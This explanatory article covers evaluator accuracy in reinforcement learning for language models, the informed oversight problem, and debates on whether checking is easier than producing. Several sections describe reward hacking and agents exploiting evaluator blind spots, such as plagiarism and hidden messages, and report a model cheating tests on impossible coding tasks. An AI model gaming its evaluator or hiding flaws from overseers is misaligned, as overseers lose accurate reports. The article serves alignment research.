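# How the capability of an evaluator limits its usefulness for improving an agent

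## How an evaluator's scores change an agent

Developers can improve a language model by training it to imitate good answers. They can also let the model write its own answers, score them, and train it to produce more like the ones that scored well. Imitation requires someone who can write good answers, while scoring requires only a person or system that can tell better answers from worse ones. Much of the recent progress of language models in mathematics and programming comes from training on scored answers.

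The agent is the model being trained. Papers on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which models learn from rewards, call it the policy. The evaluator is the person, program or other model that scores the agent's outputs. Its scores are estimates of the ground truth, which is the real quality of an output. The agent learns only from these estimates, so it learns the wrong thing where they are wrong.

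Researchers disagree about how good the estimate has to be. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty evaluators. Some concluded that an imperfect evaluator is good enough, while in others the errors ruined the training. Gupta and Joshi attribute most of this conflict to differences in the kinds of mistakes the evaluators made.

### The training loop

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes one round of training in four steps. First, the agent receives a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and writes several answers, which differ because a language model picks each word partly at random. Second, the evaluator scores every answer. Third, the training program compares each score with the others in the group and converts it into an advantage, which is positive for a better-than-average answer and negative for a worse one. Fourth, the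 program adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The next round uses another prompt, but a run may return to the same problem hundreds or thousands of times, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

Rejection sampling is a simpler variant. The developer keeps the highest-scoring answers and fine-tunes the model on them as if a person had written them, without computing advantages.

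In both versions the evaluator only sorts answers the agent has already written. If the agent has no chance of writing a correct answer to a problem, the loop cannot create that chance, and in the equations of Rad and colleagues the probability stays at zero.

### Kinds of evaluator

The most direct evaluator is a person who reads the output. Reading every output of a long run would cost too much, so human judgment usually enters through a reward model, a second network that predicts what people would prefer. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit the reward model to them, and finally run the loop with the reward model as evaluator. Raters normally compare two answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026),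 points out that this is much easier than writing an ideal answer.

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the model puts the probability that a rater prefers A at

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

A lead of one point means that raters choose A about 73% of the time, and a lead of three points means about 95%. Only differences between scores matter. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. These scores only approximate the raters' preferences, and an agent can drift towards outputs where the approximation is poor. To slow that drift, developers commonly subtract a penalty that grows as the agent's behavior moves away from that of a reference model, usually the one it started from. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures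 how much one probability distribution differs from another.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model compares outputs in place of a person. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) found that AI labels worked about as well as human ones for training on summaries and dialogue. Having a language model score each output directly, without a reward model, worked better still. A language model that evaluates outputs this way is called a judge. Lambert offers the rule of thumb that human feedback is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback has little noise but a lot of bias. Bias matters because random mistakes partly cancel out over many updates, while a mistake that a judge makes consistently keeps pushing the agent in the same direction.

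The third family is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. A checking function replaces the reward model and gives a fixed reward for a correct output and nothing otherwise. For mathematics, the function checks the final answer. If the problem is to add up all primes below 20, the agent writes out its reasoning and puts the result in a marked box, and the function compares the contents of the box with 77. For programming, the function runs unit tests, which call the agent's code on known inputs. Lambert gives the example of a Fibonacci function tested on the inputs 0, 1 and 10.

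The group behind the method first meant to call it reinforcement learning with *ground truth* rewards. They changed the name because a checking function can accept many different solutions where no single reference answer exists. The change was also apt because an incorrect program can pass a check. For example, a program that only stored the three expected Fibonacci values would pass all three tests. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) acknowledges that even its own "error-free" tests are finite and so do not establish that a program is correct on every input.

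### One update, worked through

The most widely used rule for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) proposed. It computes the advantage of an answer from the other answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose the agent answers a problem four times and only the first answer is correct. A perfect evaluator gives the scores 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. The update makes the first answer more likely and the other three less likely.

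If the evaluator also wrongly accepts the second answer, the scores become 1, 1, 0, 0, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. The update now reinforces the wrong second answer as strongly as the correct first one, which it reinforces less than before. The error does not shrink the update as a whole. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that for yes-or-no scores the GRPO update equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by a contrast between the accepted and the rejected answers, and the mistaken verdict raises that standard deviation from 0.43 to 0.5.

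The result is worse if the evaluator rejects the correct answer and accepts a wrong one, because the wrong answer then gets the +1.73 advantage and the correct one becomes less likely along with the rest. In a group of G answers, a lone accepted answer gets an advantage of √(G − 1), whether or not it is correct. This is 2.65 in a group of eight and 7.94 in a group of 64, the size that *DeepSeekMath* used. So when a problem is too hard for the agent and every answer is wrong, one mistakenly accepted answer gets the largest advantage the formula can give. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which keeps the lone answer's advantage below 1, but training still reinforces that answer.

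If all four answers get the same score, each score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that prompt. This happens when all the answers fail, when all succeed, or when the evaluator cannot tell them apart. Such unanimous groups are common even with a perfect evaluator. An agent that solves a problem with probability p produces a unanimous group of G answers with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to the measured solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset and found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. For a problem that the agent solves one time in twenty, the probability of a unanimous group is 66% with eight answers and about 4% with 64. Another variant, DAPO, discards unanimous groups and samples more prompts to replace them.

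### Measuring an evaluator's mistakes

To describe an evaluator in general, one compares its verdicts with the ground truth over many answers. Take a hundred answers, forty of them correct, and an evaluator with these verdicts:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the evaluator accepts, here 32 of 40, or 0.8. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 12 of 60, or 0.2. Youden's index, J, is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, or 0.6 in this example. A perfect evaluator has a J of 1. When J is zero, the evaluator accepts wrong and correct answers at the same rate, so its verdicts carry no information about which answers are correct. When J is negative, it accepts wrong answers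 at a higher rate than correct ones. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, the sign of J determines whether the agent gets better or worse, and its size mainly affects how fast.

Accuracy alone doesn't show this. An evaluator that rejected all hundred answers would be right 60% of the time, but its J would be zero and the agent would learn nothing from its scores.

Many evaluators give graded scores, so someone must choose a threshold for accepting an answer. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold, and J is the height of a point on that curve above the diagonal that represents guessing. The area under the curve, AUC, summarizes all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For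 the yes-or-no verdicts in the table, AUC is (1 + J)/2, or 0.8.

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between verdict and truth. From the four cells and the four totals of the table one gets

(32 × 48 − 12 × 8) / √(44 × 56 × 40 × 60) ≈ 0.59.

Unlike J, the Matthews coefficient depends on what share of the agent's answers are correct. On harder problems, the agent might get only 10 in 100 right. If the same evaluator still accepted 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, it would accept 8 correct answers and 18 wrong ones. J would still be 0.6, but the Matthews coefficient would drop to 0.41, and most accepted answers would now be wrong.

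Evaluators in use vary considerably in accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule-based answer checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge wrongly rejected 16.2% and wrongly accepted 33.6%. J is therefore about 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge. Measured error rates depend on the accuracy of the labels used to calculate them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) counted 8.82% of the agent's attempts as false positives rewarded by weak unit tests, but only about half of these contained wrong code.

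All of these numbers are averages, so they don't show which kinds of answers the evaluator gets wrong. Gupta and Joshi separate random errors, which are equally likely on any answer, from systematic ones, which depend on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. An agent can't learn to cause random errors, but it can learn to cause systematic ones, because each time the feature appears and is rewarded, the update makes the feature more likely. This leads to reward hacking, in which the agent's score rises because it exploits the evaluator's errors, while real quality stalls or falls. The feature can be as simple as a single colon, which some language-model judges have approved as a complete response.

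### Three senses of capability

Calling an evaluator "capable" can mean that it could do the task itself, that it recognises good solutions (which J and AUC measure), or that its verdicts stay reliable while an agent trains to get high scores from it. An evaluator can easily have one of these abilities without the others.

An answer checker that compares two strings cannot do mathematics, but it recognises correct answers very well because somebody who could do the mathematics wrote the answer key. Unit tests likewise rely on the ability of whoever wrote them. Without a key or a test, the hope is that judging is easier than doing. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues explicitly assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior. If this holds, people can train agents to do things they could not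 do themselves. The assumption fails when the output is a bare yes or no, because checking it is then no easier than answering the question. Leike, Krueger and colleagues expected the advantage to return once the agent must also explain its answer, since an explanation is typically easier to check than to produce.

There is some direct evidence that an evaluator need not be better at the task than the agent. Lee and colleagues labeled the data with the same model they were about to train, and the trained agent still outperformed the supervised baseline. That result is for summaries and dialogue, where quality is a matter of preference, and may not hold for hard proofs.

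Of an evaluator's abilities, the least is known about how well it withstands the agent it scores. Gupta and Joshi observe that nearly all published error rates come from a fixed set of outputs, whereas in training the outputs change with every update. They conclude that accuracy measured before training is weak evidence of robustness during it. *DeepSeekMath* had already noted in 2024 that an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current agent, and tried retraining the reward model on the agent's newer outputs.

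How far an evaluator can improve an agent may depend on which problems the evaluator can solve, or on which solutions it can recognize as correct. If the limit is what the evaluator can solve, nobody can train a system to do mathematics beyond their own ability, except on problems whose answers are already known. If the limit is what the evaluator can recognize, it is higher to the extent that checking a solution is easier than finding one. A long training run may lower that limit again as the agent comes to produce more of the incorrect solutions that the evaluator accepts.

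## The argument that an evaluator must know what the agent knows

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that training can go wrong even when the evaluator is more capable than the agent. Suppose a developer wants an agent to produce original art, and the agent makes an impressive painting by copying one from its training data. An evaluator who has never seen the source can't tell the copy from an original, however well they understand painting, and gives both the same score. To do better, the evaluator would have to learn how the agent made the painting. Christiano called the task of giving the evaluator that knowledge the "informed oversight problem".

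### What the score has to get right

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, puts the problem formally. Agent A produces an output y, evaluator B gives it the score B(y), and U(y) is its real value. The incentive is right if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which means that A has no information that would predict the direction of B's error. If E_A stands for the expected value given everything A knows, one way to write the condition is

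E_A[B(y)] = E_A[U(y)] for every output y that A could produce.

When this holds, the output with the highest expected score also has the highest expected value. B can still make large mistakes, as long as nothing A knows helps predict them. A counts as knowing something, even without awareness, if the information is in its parameters or computation and affects its output.

The condition is stricter than being right on average. Suppose an original painting is worth 10 points and a copy nothing, and B has learned that one fine painting in ten is a copy. B's best estimate for any fine painting is then 9 points, which is right on average. But A knows which paintings are copies, and B scores them the same as originals, so training does nothing to discourage copying. If the copies look slightly better than A's originals, training encourages copying. Lowering the score of every painting would not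 help, because copies and originals would still score the same.

### Why greater ability is not enough

B could be better than A at every task anyone thought to test and still fail this condition, because A may have thoughts while choosing y that B never has. In discussing what he called adequate oversight, Christiano similarly argued that an agent that thinks for itself can find an argument or a fact that its overseer never finds.

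Arbital illustrates this with a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions. A solves the puzzle but hands over only part of the solution, and B has to decide whether that part belongs to any complete solution. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions B finds will not match A's part. Another example uses a one-way function such as SHA-256, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A's task is to pick any string that begins with 111, apply the function to it, and output the result. B sees only the result and has no good way to score it.

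In a third example, A should produce pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. If B can't detect the messages, it has to score all the pictures alike, so it either rewards the ones with messages or fails to reward the clean ones.

A comment on the Arbital entry points out that in the Sudoku and one-way-function examples, A can prove that its output is good by handing over the full solution or the original string, and B can reward it for doing so. The comment contrasts this with the cat pictures, where a short proof can show that a picture isn't clean but not that it is. Plagiarism is similar, because the source painting proves that the agent copied, but no comparable document proves that it didn't. An agent trained for high scores has no incentive to produce evidence against its own work.

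### Proposed remedies

The most direct remedy is to show B the agent's reasoning along with its output. If B could use all the information A has, its score would satisfy the condition, but according to Arbital, B would need to understand something about how A works internally. This is sometimes feasible, as when A looks up paintings in an external memory and B can check which ones A looked at. If A has memorized a painting in its parameters, there is no lookup to inspect, and Christiano thought that evaluators would need new techniques to recover the information.

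Reading the agent's reasoning also helps most when the agent reasons about how to fool its evaluator, but training can lead an agent to exploit the evaluator's errors without any such reasoning. A line of thought about an unrelated subject may happen to lead to outputs that the evaluator overrates. Training then reinforces that line of thought, although nothing in it looks like an attempt to deceive.

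Alternatively, B could ask for an explanation. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* examines a proposal by Christiano in which the agent chooses both an action and an explanation, and its reward is B's evaluation of the action plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. This gives the agent a reason to withhold a good explanation if giving it would lower the evaluation too much. If admitting to a copy lowers the evaluation by nine points and a full explanation adds two, the agent gets more reward by staying silent. Raising the bonus to ten points would give it a reason to admit the copy, but because the agent also picks the action, it would then gain from actions that leave it a lot to explain. The discussion on Arbital raises the same worry, that the agent would choose actions because they are rich in information.

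The evaluator could also reject whatever it doesn't understand. Christiano's example is an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that people can't follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it and give up many things the AI could do for them. The rule is also hard to apply, since nearly every action has some consequences that the evaluator understands and others that it doesn't. It would not catch the plagiarist, because an evaluator looking at a copied painting doesn't notice that it has missed anything.

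### Is checking easier than producing?

If checking an output takes much less ability than producing it, an evaluator might have enough spare capacity to find most of what the agent leaves out. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that checking is easier in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which implies that for a large class of formal problems it is harder to find a solution than to check one. Sports fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, shoppers can compare phones they could not build, and companies judge employees' work in a fraction of the time it took to do. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. Wei also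 gives the example of Sudoku, which is trivial to check if the agent hands over the whole grid, whereas Arbital's Sudoku is hard to check only because the agent hands over just part of it.

Leike's most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper takes at least 1,000 hours of work, while reviewing it takes 12 (four reviews of three hours each). Even so, separate committees reached the same decision on 77% of papers, and they agreed 94% of the time on accepting the papers rated highly enough for a talk. Much of the 77% could arise by chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were right, because both committees could overlook the same flaw.

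Leike also lists exceptions. Signing your name is easier than judging whether a squiggle is your signature. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell without laboratory equipment whether a pill contains what its label lists, and many bad supplements are on the market. Outputs that someone designed to mislead may be much harder to check than ordinary ones. For instance, someone can plant a hidden behavior in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible would miss the problem in the training code. When reviewers can't safely run a piece of code, Leike thinks rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

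John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, rejects the general principle that checking is easier than producing. The class NP consists, roughly, of the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP supports only the much weaker claim that checking is easier than producing *among problems where checking is easy*. Outside that class, checking can be harder. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Christiano about AI to whether solutions are generally easy to verify, because if they are, people can safely delegate work to others, including to AI.

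Defenders of the principle answer that an evaluator needn't be able to judge every possible program. Someone who asks for a program that stops and gets an obscure one can ask for a clearer one. Skeptics reply that this works poorly against an adversary, who will look for a program that seems clear but isn't. They say peer review is easier than writing papers only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. Training can have the same effect as an adversary without anyone intending it, as happens in reward hacking.

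The defenders' best point is that a flaw may be hard to find but easy to confirm. Reviewing a large program for security holes is very difficult, since the attacker needs only one hole and the reviewer has to look everywhere. But the reviewer can usually confirm a reported hole quickly, so a second AI could do the searching, as in debate between models. The Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, provides some evidence for this. Defenders who looked at entries found the tricks fairly easy to recognize once someone had pointed them out. Still, confirming every reported flaw does not show that none remain, and any list of known examples would omit flaws that people can't recognize even with help.

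Much of the disagreement depends on what the agent gives the evaluator. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but checking that the result is a product of exactly two primes can be very hard from the result alone. If the agent also supplies the two primes, the check is easy. Checking is therefore a reliable advantage when a good output comes with a short proof and the evaluator can require the agent to provide it. This is a weaker reply to the plagiarism example, where only bad outputs have a short proof.

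### When a model checks facts better than it recalls them

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that the ease of checking factual knowledge also depends on how much a model has seen of a fact and what it learned afterwards. The argument so far has treated ease of checking as a property of the task. The researchers invented 150 facts, such as that "Hoibalbali" cures a disease called "Blue Striped Axzazari", and wrote ten sentences stating each one. They trained eight open models on these sentences, then tested whether each model could name the cure, accept the correct cure, and reject a wrong one.

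All eight models learned to verify facts before they learned to recall them. Early in training, a model could verify a fact with accuracy well above chance but almost never produce it. This gap generally closed with more exposure, though the smallest Phi-4 model kept a gap throughout. The period when verification was ahead was not visible in the training loss. When the researchers continued training on unrelated facts, recall collapsed and verification declined more slowly, so the gap returned.

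Davidson and colleagues then took models that had learned the original facts and trained them on sentences with new answers. The models switched to producing the new answers and almost stopped producing the old ones, yet when asked to check answers, they accepted both. As a judge, such a model would approve outdated answers that it would now rarely give itself. They also point to earlier work by West and colleagues on a "generative AI paradox", in which models were better at generating outputs than at judging them. They caution that this work studied a different class of task, which may involve different mechanisms.

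Commercial models showed a similar pattern on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Davidson and colleagues chose these facts because the web covers some of them much more than others. The models could neither recall nor check the least-covered facts, could check but not recall better-covered ones, and could do both for the best-covered ones. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 recalled the score half the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. That gives it a J of 0.68, which is further evidence that an evaluator can recognize a correct answer without being able to produce it.

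Smaller models lost more of their ability to give a negative verdict. The table gives averages over the three datasets for Google's Gemini models, with J calculated from the two middle columns.

| Model | Recalled the fact | Accepted a correct statement | Accepted a false statement | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 17% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 25% | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 44% | 0.34 |

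More reasoning did not improve recall. It led GPT-5.4 to accept more correct statements (90%, up from 82%), but also more false ones (39%, up from 36%).

These figures probably overstate how well the models would evaluate an agent in training. The researchers made most of the false statements by altering true ones at random, for example by changing a stock price by up to 2%, whereas reward hacking would favor the false statements that the judge accepts. The choice of false statement seems to matter. In a test on the weekly US song charts, the models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position in a nearby week than at rejecting another song from the top ten, and they did worst when the song had held that position just one week earlier or later.

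### Errors that reviewers miss

The dispute matters most for work that has no answer key, such as alignment research. Leike's optimism in 2022 depended on a plan to have AI do this research while people evaluate it. He argued that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to do, human researchers would also be in trouble, because nobody who found a solution could convince the others. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, he was more optimistic about alignment than ever, but reported little progress on hard tasks that lack clear criteria, despite much of a year's work. People can still read and understand what today's models produce. Once they no longer can, Leike wrote, improving a model would feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at". He expects people to be able to follow a human-level AI researcher's work, since it is in their own field, and to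 leave the harder problem to such AI researchers.

Evidence suggests that automated research works where progress is measurable. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) had AI systems work on ten known failures and scored their work with public benchmarks and automated audits. It warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

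Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) focus on that kind of research in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and argue that AI systems doing this research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of them tried to sabotage the work. They are concerned with what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned test model reveals about the next real model. Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons why AI mistakes would be harder to catch.

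Optimization pressure is the reason closest to informed oversight. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Suppose an agent makes two kinds of error equally often, and reviewers catch 90% of one kind and 10% of the other. At first they catch half of all errors. If training eliminates the kind they usually catch, the agent makes half as many errors, but reviewers catch only 10% of those that remain. Someone who still assumed that reviewers catch half of all errors would greatly overestimate how safe the work was.

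AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. A research agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to a model that it is being tested. Some arguments may rely on concepts that people can't understand. Models that share training data and parameters may also make the same mistakes, so ten papers that seem to support one another could all contain the same error. According to the paper's introduction, the volume of AI-written research would also put reviewers under pressure to read quickly.

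Other sciences recover from bad judgments because later experiments expose them. Physicists widely accepted the luminiferous ether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiment and theory forced them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this kind of correction, because the experiment that exposes an overly favorable safety assessment may be the release of a dangerous system. Training agents on related tasks that are easier to check doesn't remove the problem, since someone still has to establish that success on those tasks carries over to the harder ones.

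Their argument is mostly conceptual. They cite current failures, including Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, but evaluators caught these failures. Measuring how many errors get past reviewers is harder, because someone has to know where the errors are. Bowkis and colleagues propose to measure this by having one team use an AI agent to plant errors in a collection of research papers while another team, also using AI, tries to find them.

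## How much improvement an evaluator of given accuracy can produce

An evaluator that overlooks some errors can still improve an agent. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much with the generation-verification gap. This is the rise in the average quality of an agent's outputs when outputs with higher scores get more weight. If A is the agent, E the evaluator and Q the average quality, then

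gap(A, E) = Q(A reweighted by E's scores) − Q(A).

Song and colleagues write J where this formula has Q, but J already stands for Youden's index.

Reweighting multiplies the probability of each output by a weight that depends on its score, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. In rejection sampling, the weight is 1 for scores that reach a threshold and 0 for the rest. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β, the weight is e^(score/β), so a weaker penalty shifts more probability to the highest-scoring outputs. In both cases, the change in average quality equals the covariance of weight and quality divided by the average weight. Average quality rises if better outputs tend to get larger weights and falls if worse ones do.

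Training turns this gap into an improvement under three conditions. The agent's outputs must vary in quality, the scores must carry information about that quality, and the update must be faithful, meaning that the trained agent performs about as well as the reweighted outputs. If the two differ in quality by at most ε, training improves the agent by at least the gap minus ε.

Measuring the gap before training also avoids the common mistake of confusing better formatting with better answers. When Song and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen-1.5 models on the models' own filtered answers, accuracy rose by more than the gap because the models also learned to present answers in the format the benchmark required.

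### Keeping only accepted answers

For answers that are simply right or wrong, the gap follows from three numbers: the agent's accuracy p, the evaluator's true-positive rate t and its false-positive rate f. Of all the agent's answers, a share pt are correct and pass the evaluator, while a share (1 − p)f are wrong and pass anyway. Accuracy among the accepted answers is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

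Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, use this formula for a system that keeps sampling until the evaluator accepts an answer. An agent that learned to reproduce the accepted answers faithfully would have the same accuracy. Subtracting the original accuracy p gives the gain:

gain = p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The term t − f is J, so an evaluator with a J of zero produces no gain. The denominator, a, is the share of answers that the evaluator accepts. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) contains a result that rearranges to the same formula. That result also implies that filtering removes a fraction pJ/a of the agent's errors.

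Suppose an agent gets 60 of 100 answers right, and the evaluator accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. It accepts 54 correct answers and 12 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 0.60 among all answers to 0.82 among accepted ones. A stronger agent gets 90 of 100 right, but its mistakes are harder to detect, and the evaluator accepts 80% of them. If it still accepts 90% of correct answers, it accepts 81 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, and accuracy rises only from 0.90 to 0.91.

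| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before filtering | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| True-positive rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False-positive rate | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| J | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy after filtering | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Share of errors removed | 55% | 10% |

The gain is smaller for the stronger agent mainly because the evaluator can no longer detect the mistakes. The stronger agent also had less room to improve, but that explains little of the difference. If the evaluator had still accepted only 30% of wrong answers, filtering would have raised the stronger agent's accuracy to 0.96 and removed 64% of its errors. To compare agents of different strength, Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the improvement still possible on it.

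### Fresh mistakes and repeated mistakes

The formula describes one round of filtering. The effect of later rounds depends on whether the evaluator repeats its mistakes. One round multiplies the odds, the ratio of correct to wrong answers, by t/f, which is 3 for the weaker agent in the table.

If the evaluator's mistakes are random and independent in each round, every round multiplies the odds by 3 again. The odds rise from 1.5 to 4.5 to 13.5, so accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.82 to 0.93 and keeps approaching 1. Progress can still be slow when t/f is close to 1. Raising accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 takes three rounds when t/f is 3, but 21 when it is 1.125, as it is for the stronger agent.

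If the evaluator instead accepts the same wrong outputs every time, the share of correct outputs stops rising at 0.82. After the first round, the agent produces only outputs that the evaluator accepts, 54 correct for every 12 wrong, so the evaluator accepts all of them in the second round. Its true-positive and false-positive rates on these outputs are both 1, so its J drops to zero even though the evaluator has not changed.

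Real evaluators make some mistakes of each kind. A second evaluator can help to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Song and colleagues had the model Qwen-2 72B check its own mathematics answers in three ways: by the probability it assigned to the word "Correct", by a reasoned yes-or-no verdict, and by a reasoned score out of ten. Each method alone produced a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points. Keeping only the answers that passed all three raised the gap to 3.65 points.

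### J and the speed of learning

In reinforcement learning, the evaluator scores new answers after every small update. Rad and colleagues analyze this process with a mean-field model, which follows the average effect of the updates and ignores the luck of individual samples. In its simplest form, the agent's probability p of solving a given problem changes at the rate

η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the evaluator's verdicts.

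J appears because the average scores of correct and wrong answers differ by t − f, and GRPO divides this difference by the standard deviation, which gives J/σ. One factor of p(1 − p) appears because the agent must produce both correct and wrong answers for the evaluator to compare. The second appears because a probability close to 0 or 1 changes very little when the model's parameters change.

Accuracy on the problem therefore rises towards 100% when J is positive, drifts at random when J is zero and falls towards 0% when J is negative. Training with an evaluator whose J is 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one.

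Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They scored each program with unit tests and then flipped some verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run, without a KL penalty. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Solved after training |
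|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The order fits the theory, and the agent collapsed once J was below zero. The length limit on answers may have contributed to that collapse. A failing agent may write longer answers, and the training software gave zero reward to any answer over the limit, which would lower J further. The experiment doesn't show that noisy training eventually catches up with clean training, because the runs ended while the noisy agents were still behind.

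In the two settings with a J of 0.3, false positives slowed learning more than false negatives did, at least in this run. The difference in σ can explain this. For a problem that the agent solves 13% of the time, an evaluator that rejects 70% of correct answers accepts almost nothing, so σ is small and J/σ is large. An evaluator that accepts 70% of wrong answers has a much larger σ, and learning is less than half as fast. The equation predicts the opposite late in training, when the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/n after n steps if the evaluator rejects some correct answers, but in proportion to 1/n² if it never does.

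A KL penalty changes the endpoint of training as well as its speed. Training settles where the penalty and the reward balance. With a positive J, the agent ends up better than the reference model but short of perfect, and a lower J leaves it closer to the reference. Gupta and Joshi point out that, under a KL penalty, longer training alone does not necessarily make up for a noisy evaluator.

Other experiments in their survey only partly support the theory. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which corresponds to a J of 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. Yan and colleagues found that judges that were at most 81% accurate left an agent worse than it started. On an equal mix of correct and wrong answers,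 81% accuracy means a J of 0.62, which should have been more than enough for the agent to improve. A positive average J therefore does not guarantee improvement when the evaluator's mistakes are systematic and the agent can learn to exploit them.

### The limit on stricter evaluation

Raising the threshold of an evaluator that gives graded scores lowers both t and f, and it improves accuracy among the accepted answers only if f falls by a larger proportion. For the agent with an accuracy of 0.60, a strict threshold that accepts 30% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones raises that accuracy from 0.82 to 0.98, but the agent needs 5.4 attempts per accepted answer instead of 1.5. If the threshold accepts 30% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, t/f is still 3, so accuracy stays at 0.82 despite the extra attempts.

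Dorner and colleagues prove that the best achievable accuracy depends on the start of the ROC curve, where the evaluator accepts hardly any wrong answers. If the curve starts at the origin with slope s, accuracy approaches

ps / (ps + 1 − p)

as the threshold rises. For this agent, a slope of 3 gives a ceiling of 0.82 and a slope of 30 gives 0.98. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong answer, there is no ceiling below 1. Best-of-N sampling, in which a system draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, approaches the same limit as N grows.

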